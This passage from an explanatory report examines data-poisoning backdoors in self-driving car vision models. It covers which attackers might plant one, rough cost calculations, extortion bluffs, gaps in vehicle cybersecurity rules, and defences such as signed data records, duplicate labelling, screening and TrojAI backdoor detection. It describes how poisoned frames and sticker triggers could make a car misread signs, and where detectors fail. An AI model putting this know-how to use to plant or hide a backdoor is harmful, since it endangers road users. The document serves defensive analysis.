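But this advantage exists only if the poisoned data gets into the training set and its effect survives. The backdoor also has to overcome sign memory. If the car has ten independent chances to detect a stop sign on each approach, the backdoor would need to work about 99% of the time at each one to hide the sign on 90% of approaches. The cones that Liao and colleagues photographed on closed roads worked 57% of the time. Results on object detectors are also mixed. *BadDet+* reports that poisoned data alone often couldn't make them miss objects reliably.

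A patient attacker may not need a backdoor for a car that anyone can rent, because they can keep testing patches until one works. Testing is harder with a robotaxi, because a passenger can't drive it past a dozen altered signs in an empty car park, and every attempt on a public street gives the company a recording to investigate. Attackers therefore have the most reason to prefer a backdoor to a patch when the target is a robotaxi. Robotaxis also have maps, lidar and separate safety checks, which make one misread sign less likely to cause a crash.

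## Who would choose poisoning, and at what cost

A backdoor takes months to plant and may never work. It therefore suits an attacker who can wait, who has or can buy access to the training data, and who benefits if a failure looks like an ordinary software fault. Few people who might want to harm a self-driving car company meet all three conditions.

| Attacker | Aim | Likely resources | Would a backdoor help? | Obvious alternative |
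|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters | Disrupt a service and get attention | Volunteers, little money | Hardly, because nobody would see a protest | Traffic cones |
| Extortionists | Get paid soon | Money, hackers, stolen passwords | Poorly, because it is slow and hard to prove | Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until it pays |
| Competitor | Win a rival's customers | Money and experts | A little, but a crash could hurt the whole industry | Hire the rival's engineers |
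| Short seller | Make a share price fall | Money | In principle, but the timing is unpredictable | Publicise the cars' real mistakes |
| Disgruntled employee | Revenge | Access, little money | Only for someone very patient | Delete files or stop training jobs |
| Terrorist group | Kill people and take the credit | Some money, few experts | Poorly, because it looks like an accident | Attack people directly |
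| Someone targeting one person | Harm the victim without suspicion | Varies | A little, if the victim's route is predictable | Tamper with the victim's car |
| State | Prepare for a crisis | Large budget, spies, power over suppliers | Yes, if it can get access | Hack a supplier or the update system |

### Attackers with better options

Protesters who put a cone on a robotaxi's bonnet strand the car and get a good photograph. If a hidden fault made the car miss a stop sign instead, onlookers would blame bad software and wouldn't recognise a protest. Some people do poison AI as a protest when it takes almost no effort. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which quotes the news site The Register, describes a campaign called Poison Fountain. Its organisers, who work in the AI industry, ask website owners to add links that feed poisoned data to AI companies' web crawlers.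 Anyone with a website can join in, but the public can't add data to a driving company's recordings this way.

A disgruntled employee already has the access that others would have to buy. But the known saboteurs mostly stopped jobs, deleted files or crashed servers, which hurt their employers immediately. Raff and colleagues similarly argue that someone who wants a hospital patient to get the wrong diagnosis could alter a scan to fool the software that reads it, but that changing the patient's medical record would be much easier.

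A short seller profits if a company's share price falls. A backdoor could cause the fall, but holding a short position costs money, and the attacker can't predict which software release will contain the backdoor. Waymo would be a poor target because it belongs to Alphabet, which makes most of its money elsewhere. Tesla would be a better one, but its cars already make mistakes that a short seller can legally film and publish. A competitor has an extra reason to hesitate, since a fatal crash could make people distrust the competitor's cars too.

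A fault that looks like an accident would not serve much of a terrorist group's purpose. The group would also need machine learning expertise and access to the developer's data, whereas driving an ordinary vehicle into a crowd requires neither.

Somebody who wants to kill one person might value an apparent accident more, but they would have to poison a whole company's data to affect one car, and the victim would have to be in a car with the right software when it encountered the trigger. Hacking the victim's car would be more precise, though it isn't easy either. Pwn2Own Automotive, a contest for security researchers, has offered up to $500,000 for remotely taking over Tesla's Autopilot with full access to the underlying system, and $400,000 without that access, according to SecurityWeek. At the January 2026 contest, researchers earned $1,047,000 for 76 vulnerabilities, but the largest single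 reward was $60,000, for hacking a charger (SecurityWeek, 2026). So nobody won the Autopilot prize that year, either because the attack is very hard or because those who can do it have better-paying buyers.

### What extortionists do to carmakers

Extortionists often attack the car industry, and the public cases involve ordinary computer systems. *Ransomware Attacks on Automotive and Smart Mobility More Than Doubled in 2025* (2026), from the vehicle-security company Upstream, counts 494 publicly reported incidents in the sector in 2025. Ransomware accounted for 44% of attacks and more than doubled in a year. Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, reports a smaller rise of almost 50% in public ransomware incidents. Both companies benefit if carmakers are worried, but their figures both show an increase.

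Some extortion now affects the cars themselves. Upstream describes attackers who got into the systems that let owners control their cars by phone. They locked the owners out, took over functions such as the ignition, and demanded a ransom, without needing to tamper with a driving model.

In the most expensive attack, in 2025, callers posing as Jaguar Land Rover staff persuaded employees to give them passwords, then used these to move through the company's networks. The Next Web's *Russian hackers were behind the Jaguar Land Rover attack* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that production stopped for nearly six weeks. The company's UK plants normally build about 1,000 cars a day (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost to the economy at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) and counted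 more than 5,000 affected organisations.

Attacks like this continue. On 6 December 2026, LG Energy Solution, one of the largest makers of electric-car batteries, detected an intrusion and halted production worldwide. Seven of its 15 factories had restarted by the next day (Antoniuk, 2026, *Battery giant LG Energy Solution restarts some factories after cyberattack halts production*). South Korean media reported that the company suspected ransomware, but the company has not confirmed this.

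A ransomware gang can see that its attack has stopped a victim's factories, then sell the victim a key to unlock its files. A gang that used poisoned training data to plant a backdoor would have to wait for the next training run and hope that the model learned the behaviour. It would then struggle to prove to the victim that the backdoor existed, let alone that the gang had removed it.

### What poisoning could offer a state

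Groups linked to Russia already try to poison training data collected from the open web. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, contains material from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. It describes the network as almost certainly meant to influence language models. OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) describes thousands of fake sites and Wikipedia clones that the Kremlin-linked Social Design Agency created partly for the same purpose. These campaigns are good evidence that a state would be willing to poison AI, but publishing web pages is much easier than getting into a driving company's storage.

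If a state did get in, poisoning could let it affect a whole fleet, delay the attack, repeat it and plausibly deny it, but each of these advantages is smaller than it first appears.

One set of poisoned frames could affect every car in a fleet, and the same kind of sticker could trigger failures repeatedly until the company reacts. Waymo restricted freeway driving about a day after each cluster of errors in construction zones. If a company responded as quickly to a backdoor, the attacker might cause only about a dozen failures, unless accomplices put up many stickers on the same night.

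A state could plant a backdoor in peacetime and trigger it in a crisis, but the backdoor would have to survive every software update in between. Assuming each update has an independent 90% chance of preserving it, the backdoor would have a 43% chance of lasting two years with quarterly updates, but only an 8% chance with monthly ones. The chance per update could be higher if the company always retrained on the same poisoned data.

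The attacker also can't test the poison on the real system beforehand. They could test it on their own model, but the developer's data, training code and checks would be different.

A backdoor offers deniability because it can pass for an ordinary mistake, but ordinary hacking can also give a state a good deal of deniability. The FBI, British agencies and several security companies helped investigate the Jaguar Land Rover attack, but investigators couldn't determine whether the Russian hackers worked for their government. Lawfare was "highly skeptical" that the Russian government had directed the attack, but Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, saw several reasons to suspect the Kremlin, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Cyber-Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*.

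Poisoning also gives the attacker more chances to get caught. If recruiting an insider, altering the data, passing the checks and placing the trigger each carried an independent 10% risk of exposure, the overall risk would be about 34%. A criminal who was caught might go to prison, while a state might lose its spies in the company and face retaliation.

Doubts about whether such attacks are worthwhile extend to governments. In a primer for policymakers, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the benefits of using attacks on machine learning offensively often don't outweigh the drawbacks. Its argument concerns the United States, which could gain by setting norms of restraint. A government that cared less about such norms might decide differently.

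### The cost of one success

A rough calculation can show how valuable a backdoor would have to be. Suppose the attacker spends $1 million on access to the training data, and each step has the following chance of working if the earlier steps have worked.

| Step | Assumed chance |
|---|---|
| The poisoned data enters the training set | 50% |
| The backdoor survives training | 20% |
| The affected model ships | 50% |
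| The trigger works on the road | 50% |

The joint chance is 2.5%, so the cost in dollars per expected success is

$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 40{,}000{,}000$

Success here means that a car makes the error the attacker intended, whether or not anybody gets hurt. The $40 million is the average cost per success over many attempts, and a single $1 million attempt would have a 39 in 40 chance of failing.

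The $1 million is a guess, but known bribes suggest the order of magnitude is reasonable. Criminals who approached a Tesla employee first offered $500,000 and, according to their go-between, later agreed to $1 million. Others bribed overseas customer-support workers to steal the records of almost 70,000 customers of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange (Infosecurity Magazine, *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*). Plaintiffs suing the outsourcing firm TaskUs allege that its staff received $200 per photograph of customer data and more than $500,000 in total (MEXC). Coinbase expects the breach to cost up to $400 million (Fortune (2025)). These workers only had to copy data, and altering it unnoticed is harder and would probably cost more.

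Computing power adds almost nothing to the cost of poisoning. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a study of how to choose the most effective poisoned examples for a language model, needed about 76 hours of graphics-processor time for one small benchmark. At an assumed $3 an hour, that costs about $230.

By comparison, an adversarial patch that costs an assumed $1,000 and works one time in fifteen costs $15,000 per expected success and affects one car. Poisoning then pays only if one success is worth more than 2,600 patch attacks. If the backdoor caused a dozen failures before the company reacted, each failure would still have to be worth more than 200 patch attacks.

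The one-in-fifteen figure for patches comes from road tests by Wang and colleagues, in which each combination of patch, car and sign worked either every time or never. It is therefore the share of combinations that worked, not the chance of success per attempt. An attacker whose patch fails once will probably keep failing with it on the same car and sign.

The cost therefore depends heavily on the car. On the one vulnerable model, two of the six stop-sign patches worked, so an attacker choosing among them at random would spend about $3,000 per success. Once the attacker finds a patch that works, the next success costs $1,000 or less, and a patch left on a sign could fool more than one car. None of the patches worked against the other three cars, so the cost there could be far above $15,000. The researchers tested no robotaxis.

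### Which assumptions matter most

Halving any of the four chances doubles the cost of a success, so the most uncertain assumptions matter most. Raising the chance of shipping or of a working trigger from 50% to 100% would only halve the cost. But the chance of surviving training could plausibly be 2% or 80%, and the cost of access could be close to nothing or many millions. The table varies these inputs, and every figure in its first five columns is an assumption.

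| Case | Access | Entry | Survival | Shipping | Trigger | Cost per success | Patch attacks for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1 million | 50% | 20% | 50% | 50% | $40 million | 2,667 |
| Backdoor rarely survives | $1 million | 50% | 2% | 50% | 50% | $400 million | 26,667 |
| Backdoor usually survives | $1 million | 50% | 80% | 50% | 50% | $10 million | 667 |
| Trigger always works | $1 million | 50% | 20% | 50% | 100% | $20 million | 1,333 |
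| Bribed labellers | $60,000 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 50% | $12 million | 800 |
| Supplier with access | $100,000 | 95% | 50% | 80% | 70% | $376,000 | 25 |
| State without access | $10 million | 80% | 40% | 60% | 70% | $74 million | 4,960 |

The estimate for bribing labellers assumes 300 false labels at $200 each, the alleged price of a photograph in the Coinbase case. The $60,000 total is cheap, but the labels have a low chance of getting past the checks, which cancels out much of the saving.

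Some researchers would put the chance of entry much lower for everyone. *Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) leaves poisoning out of its review of attacks on self-driving cars because it requires access to the training dataset. Marchiori and colleagues expect carmakers to have to produce their own datasets and check them by hand. If that made the chance of entry 1%, the starting case would cost $2 billion per success. But manual checking requires many workers, often at outside firms, and the Coinbase case shows that criminals can recruit such people. Marchiori and colleagues also treat protecting the dataset as essential for level 4 cars, so they aren't arguing that successful poisoning would be harmless.

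Poisoning is much cheaper and easier for a supplier because it doesn't have to buy access or get past another company's data checks. It also knows how it trains its model, so it can test the poison on a close copy. A state that controls such a supplier would have the same advantages, and the US rule on connected vehicles tries to limit this kind of influence. A state with a spy already working as an engineer would have these advantages too, though the spy would have to hide the changes from colleagues.

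A state without access pays more per success than the attacker in the starting case, but it might still go ahead because it can afford to lose $10 million and may value the result much more. If making a rival's vehicles fail during a crisis were worth $1 billion to it, $74 million per success would be cheap. However, a state that only wants economic damage can cause it without poisoning anything. The Jaguar Land Rover attack began with deceptive phone calls and did about $2.5 billion of damage. A state has a reason to choose a backdoor only if it wants the vehicles themselves to misbehave at a moment it chooses, and even then a harmful software update might be more reliable.

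### Demanding a ransom without poisoning anything

An extortionist could also claim to have poisoned the data without doing it. They might tell a driving company that its training data contains 300 poisoned frames and demand money for a list of them. If they had broken in and could show a few real internal files, the company would find the claim hard to dismiss.

Checking would be expensive. Suppose a company has 10 million labelled frames and pays 20 cents to review each one, for a total of $2 million. Let *q* be the probability that the claim is true, *r* the chance that the review finds the poison, *L* the loss it would prevent and *A* the cost of the review. The review is worthwhile if

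$q \times r \times L > A$

With *r* at 50% and *L* at $1 billion, the company should carry out the review if it thinks the claim has more than a 0.4% chance of being true. These figures are all assumptions, but under them a bluff wouldn't have to be very convincing to be costly. Also taking 3,871 robotaxis off the road, the number in Waymo's June recall, would cost the company about another $1.2 million a day if each normally earned $300 a day.

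Getting paid is much harder than causing this expense. A company that buys a list of poisoned frames can't tell whether the list is complete, whereas a ransomware victim can check whether the key it bought unlocks its files. The attacker could prove the claim by revealing the trigger, but the company could then test it, retrain the model and refuse to pay. Coinbase refused to pay $20 million even to attackers who had actually stolen its customers' data, and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. The bluff may therefore be more useful to people who want to hurt a company than to those who want its money. A short seller could profit from news of a claim, and a state could use one to delay a rival's release.

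No one is publicly known to have demanded a ransom from any company, in self-driving or elsewhere, by claiming to have already poisoned its training data. The closest known case is from 2025, when a ransomware group called LunaLock broke into Artists&Clients, a website where artists find customers. According to 404 Media, the group threatened to publish the stolen data and submit the artwork to AI companies for training if the site didn't pay. The threat was aimed at the site and its artists, who wouldn't want AI companies to train on the work, and the group didn't claim to have poisoned anything.

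## Whether the threat needs defences of its own

A company with records of where every training frame came from and who had changed it could check a claim of poisoning much more cheaply. But those records cost money, as do tools that search data and models for backdoors. People who take the threat seriously want companies to pay for defences aimed at poisoning. Sceptics think ordinary security, label checks and safety testing already cover most of the risk.

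GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026), a presentation from an industry standards body, treats AI security as a field of its own. It distinguishes ordinary cybersecurity, which keeps intruders out of a system's components, from AI cybersecurity, which also has to protect training data and models. Dede and colleagues wanted carmakers to validate their AI models and data systematically as part of their existing cybersecurity work. They also listed the industry's limited expertise in AI security as a problem, so a separate programme against poisoning would compete for scarce specialists.

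### What current rules require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), in force since 2021, is the main cybersecurity regulation for cars in Europe, Japan and South Korea. A carmaker must show that it manages cyber risks from development until the last car of a type leaves the road, or the authorities can refuse to approve the vehicle. The United States doesn't apply the regulation, so it doesn't cover Waymo's American robotaxis.

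None of the regulation's clauses mentions training data, machine learning or poisoning. Three entries in its annex of threats come close:

- Item 1.1 is "Abuse of privileges by staff (insider attack)", which could describe an engineer who tampers with stored data. But it concerns servers related to vehicles already on the road, which may not include the computers used for training.
- Item 12.3 covers software that somebody has "manipulated before the update process". A poisoned model arguably fits, but the listed remedy is a secure update procedure, which would deliver the poisoned model intact.
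- Item 27.1 covers "Hardware or software, engineered to enable an attack", which could describe a supplier's model with a backdoor. The remedy is to follow best practices for development.

Paragraph 7.2.2.2(b) also requires carmakers to consider "other relevant threats", and paragraph 7.3.2 requires them to manage risks from suppliers. An authority that considered poisoning relevant could therefore ask about it. But authorities mostly check documents, and they focus their own tests on the risks that the carmaker rates as high. If a carmaker rates poisoning as a low risk, probably nobody will test for it.

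In 2023, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, wrote that Regulation 155 did not consider AI and proposed 50 requirements to extend the existing rules. They work for the German parts maker ZF, the country's information security office and the testing company TÜV. They name poisoning as a threat, but the three requirements they tried out on a traffic-sign recognition system have broader aims:

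- The system's performance must stay within an allowed worst-case error, including in bad weather or under attack. A tester would discover a backdoor this way only by trying its trigger.
- The training and test data must be independent. This helps against poisoning if the test data come from different people and places, but two sets with no frames in common could still contain the same labeller's false labels.
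- The developer must be able to explain the model's decisions. An explanation could reveal that the model is responding to a sticker and ignoring the shape of the sign, but only for a picture that contains the sticker.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is a specification for AI in mass-produced vehicles. It addresses unsafe behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors". Neither this scope nor the headings of ISO's August 2024 draft mention attacks or poisoning. The nearest provisions are in clause 11, on data. According to slides from the safety consultancy exida (2025), developers must identify weaknesses in their data, analyse the dataset for safety and verify it, though it can be unclear how to meet these requirements. Verification might well catch a stop sign labelled "speed limit", whether the error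 was accidental or deliberate. ISO already lists the specification for revision, which would be a chance to cover deliberate tampering.

The most direct advice comes from NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which several US agencies wrote with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. They recommend anomaly detection to "identify and remove malicious or suspicious data points before training". They also advise companies to ask the developers of general-purpose models to certify that their training data contained nothing known to be compromised. This is a weak guarantee against a backdoor nobody has noticed. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies wrote it mainly for government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

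A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, covers measures against "attacks trying to manipulate the training dataset (data poisoning)" for high-risk AI systems. The standard may not bind carmakers directly, because the EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle laws.

### Signed records, duplicate labels and screening

To create a signed record, software computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each new clip. The company stores the hash in a database with the clip's source and label, and signs the entry cryptographically. Anyone who later changes the label has to sign a new entry, and nobody can delete the old one. The NSA and its partners advise companies to check the database before each training run and to stop the run if the check fails.

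If the ByteDance intern's accusers are right that somebody altered stored training inputs, a check like this would probably have exposed the change within a day instead of weeks. It also works against intruders who can access the storage but not the signing keys. But like the signing scheme Raff and colleagues propose, it doesn't stop staged scenes or false labels from authorised labellers.

Duplicate labelling is better at catching false labels, though colluding labellers can defeat it and clean-label attacks avoid it. Its main benefit has nothing to do with attackers. If each labeller independently gets 2% of frames wrong, and both wrong labellers always choose the same wrong answer, a majority vote of three is wrong on

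$3(0.02)^2(0.98) + (0.02)^3 \approx 0.12\%$

of frames. In a dataset of 10 million frames, the number of wrong labels would fall from 200,000 to about 12,000. At 20 cents per extra label, this would cost $4 million, or about $21 for each wrong label removed. Real labellers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult frames, so the improvement would be smaller.

Statistical screening looks for frames that don't fit their label. One common method runs every frame labelled "speed limit" through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses. Real speed-limit signs tend to form one large group, while mislabelled stop signs with yellow stickers may form a small separate group, which a person can then inspect.

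Screening can make human review much cheaper. Suppose it flags 80% of 300 poisoned frames and 1% of the clean ones in a dataset of 10 million frames. Reviewers would receive 240 poisoned frames and about 100,000 clean ones. At 20 cents each, the review would cost about $20,000, compared with $2 million for the whole dataset. But an attacker can design poisoned examples that resemble others with the same label, and a reviewer has no reason to reject a correctly labelled picture.

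In driving, unusual frames are often the most useful, so a developer that automatically deleted every suspicious frame could lose the odd signs and construction zones that its cars most need to learn about. Having people check the flagged frames is slower but safer.

The agencies also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples. The findings of Souly and colleagues and Clarke and colleagues on clean data make this doubtful advice for backdoors. Correctly labelled pictures of stickered stop signs would help, but the developer would have to know about the sticker to include them.

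### What TrojAI found

A developer can also search the finished model for a backdoor. The largest public test of this was TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Research teams submitted detection software, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*). The organisers built 19,264 models in total, about half of them with backdoors.

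Some of the early tests closely resembled an attack on a car. The organisers pasted traffic signs onto street scenes and used a coloured polygon as the trigger. In some models, the trigger worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. Later tests included object detectors that missed an object with a patch on it but still detected similar objects nearby.

Weight analysis, one of the two main methods the teams developed, looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it gets much worse on large, complex models, and it works best when the inspector has a reference set of similar models. A driving company would probably have to train that set itself, because nobody else has models like its own.

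Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many pictures. If a yellow square turns almost every stop sign into a speed-limit sign, the inspector may have found a trigger. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful method in the programme, but it needs a lot of computing power. Many versions also assume that the trigger is a small patch, so a colour change across the whole picture is harder to find. A trigger made of other cars' movements would presumably be even harder to find.

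Clean models caused many false alarms. A model can learn a shortcut by accident, such as associating cows with grass, and then respond to a harmless pattern much as a poisoned model responds to its trigger. False alarms matter more in practice than in a contest where half the models are poisoned. If a share *p* of models is poisoned, and a detector flags a share *d* of the poisoned models and *f* of the clean ones, the chance that a flagged model is really poisoned is

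$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$

Suppose the detector flags 90% of poisoned models and 5% of clean ones. About 95% of its alarms are correct if half the models are poisoned, but fewer than 2% are correct if only one model in 1,000 is poisoned.

A person can sometimes settle the matter by looking at the trigger that the software recovered. In a 2024 contest, 100 people tried to recognise triggers recovered from an image classifier, choosing from eight options each time. With a method called FEUD, 92% recognised a clownfish, but only 17% recognised a strawberry and 5% recognised wood grain, which is worse than guessing. FEUD's developers already knew what these triggers were. Researchers have used mud as a trigger against lane detectors, and its shape is no more recognisable than that of wood grain.

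Weak backdoors may also be harder to detect, which could matter for driving because physical triggers such as traffic cones often fail to activate the backdoor. Four detectors that had scored perfectly on one set of language models had widely varying results on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and in the worst case did little better than guessing. But on question-answering models, detectors did almost as well when the backdoor worked less reliably.

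Detectors for one kind of AI often failed on another, so driving companies would need to adapt them. Much of the work they could build on comes from other fields. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, reviews 115 papers on defences against attacks of all kinds, only 33 of which deal specifically with autonomous systems.

A developer that finds a backdoor may also be unable to remove it. TrojAI teams tried further training and deleting suspicious neurons, among other methods, but Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. These repairs usually make the model somewhat less accurate, so a developer that repairs a clean model after a false alarm is likely to lose accuracy without any benefit.

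TrojAI mostly left out methods for finding poisoned data because it assumed a buyer who receives only a finished model. A company that trains its own model can also examine the data, which is a considerable advantage.

### Which defences pay for themselves

A defence that also catches accidental labelling errors is useful even if no one attacks. The table ranks defences by how many of these errors they catch, from most to least.

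| Defence | Does it catch honest labelling errors? | Poisoning it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate labelling | Yes, most isolated mistakes | False labels from one labeller | Clean-label attacks, colluding labellers, changes made after labelling |
| Statistical screening | Yes, many | Groups of frames that don't fit their label | Poison designed to blend in |
| Signed records | No, but they help to trace and correct mistakes | Changes to stored data without a valid signature | Staged scenes, false labels from authorised people |
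| Inspection of the finished model | Rarely, though it may reveal accidental shortcuts | Some backdoors, wherever they came from | Unusual triggers and many backdoors in large models |

Duplicate labelling and screening are therefore the easiest defences to justify. Large developers already do some of both, which supports the sceptics' claim that ordinary quality control covers part of the risk. But a company looking only for honest mistakes may not check the rest of a labeller's work after finding a false label, even though doing so would cost little more.

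### Spending on poisoning or on likelier failures

Sceptics also object that money spent defending against poisoning can't be spent on preventing more likely failures. Waymo's cars have driven into closed construction zones and reportedly passed stopped school buses, with no sign of an attack.

Let *p* be the yearly chance of a harmful backdoor, *e* the share of that risk which a defence removes, and *L* the loss from a backdoor. If the same money spent elsewhere would prevent an expected loss of *B*, the defence is the better choice only if

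$p \times e \times L > B$

Suppose $1 million would pay either for model inspection that halves the risk of a $1 billion loss from a backdoor, or for work on construction zones that prevents a 5% chance of a $50 million recall. The construction work prevents an expected loss of $2.5 million. Inspection is better only if the yearly chance of such a backdoor loss is above 0.5%. These numbers are guesses, but 0.5% seems high for a company that controls its own data well. Reese and colleagues add some support for the sceptics, having tried TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used AI systems.

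The objection is much weaker against duplicate labelling and screening, because these also prevent ordinary failures. Better labels for construction zones would make the cars safer there whether or not anybody is poisoning the data.

People who want dedicated defences reply that a backdoor discovered after the cars are on the road can be very expensive to remove. Because no repair is certain to work, the developer may have to find and delete the poisoned frames, retrain the model from scratch, test it again and update every car. If the developer distils its models, it may have to retrain the large teacher model as well.

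The cars might have to stay off the road in the meantime. In 2026, four weeks passed between Waymo's second restriction on freeway driving and the first installation of new software. If a backdoor kept all 3,871 recalled robotaxis off the road for that long, and each normally earned $300 a day, the company would lose about $33 million in fares. Drivers of supervised cars could keep using them with the assistance features switched off, so the maker would lose less.

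This reply supports signed records more than it supports model inspection. Developers like Waymo retrain regularly anyway, so the difficult part is making sure the new model doesn't learn the same backdoor. A developer that finds one poisoned frame can use good records to look up everything else the same account supplied and work out which models trained on it. Otherwise, it might have to check the whole dataset again.

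Inspection makes more sense for a carmaker that buys finished driving software, since it usually can't see the supplier's training data or retrain the model. But if backdoors are rare, most alarms will be false, and the carmaker will need the supplier's help to tell which are real.
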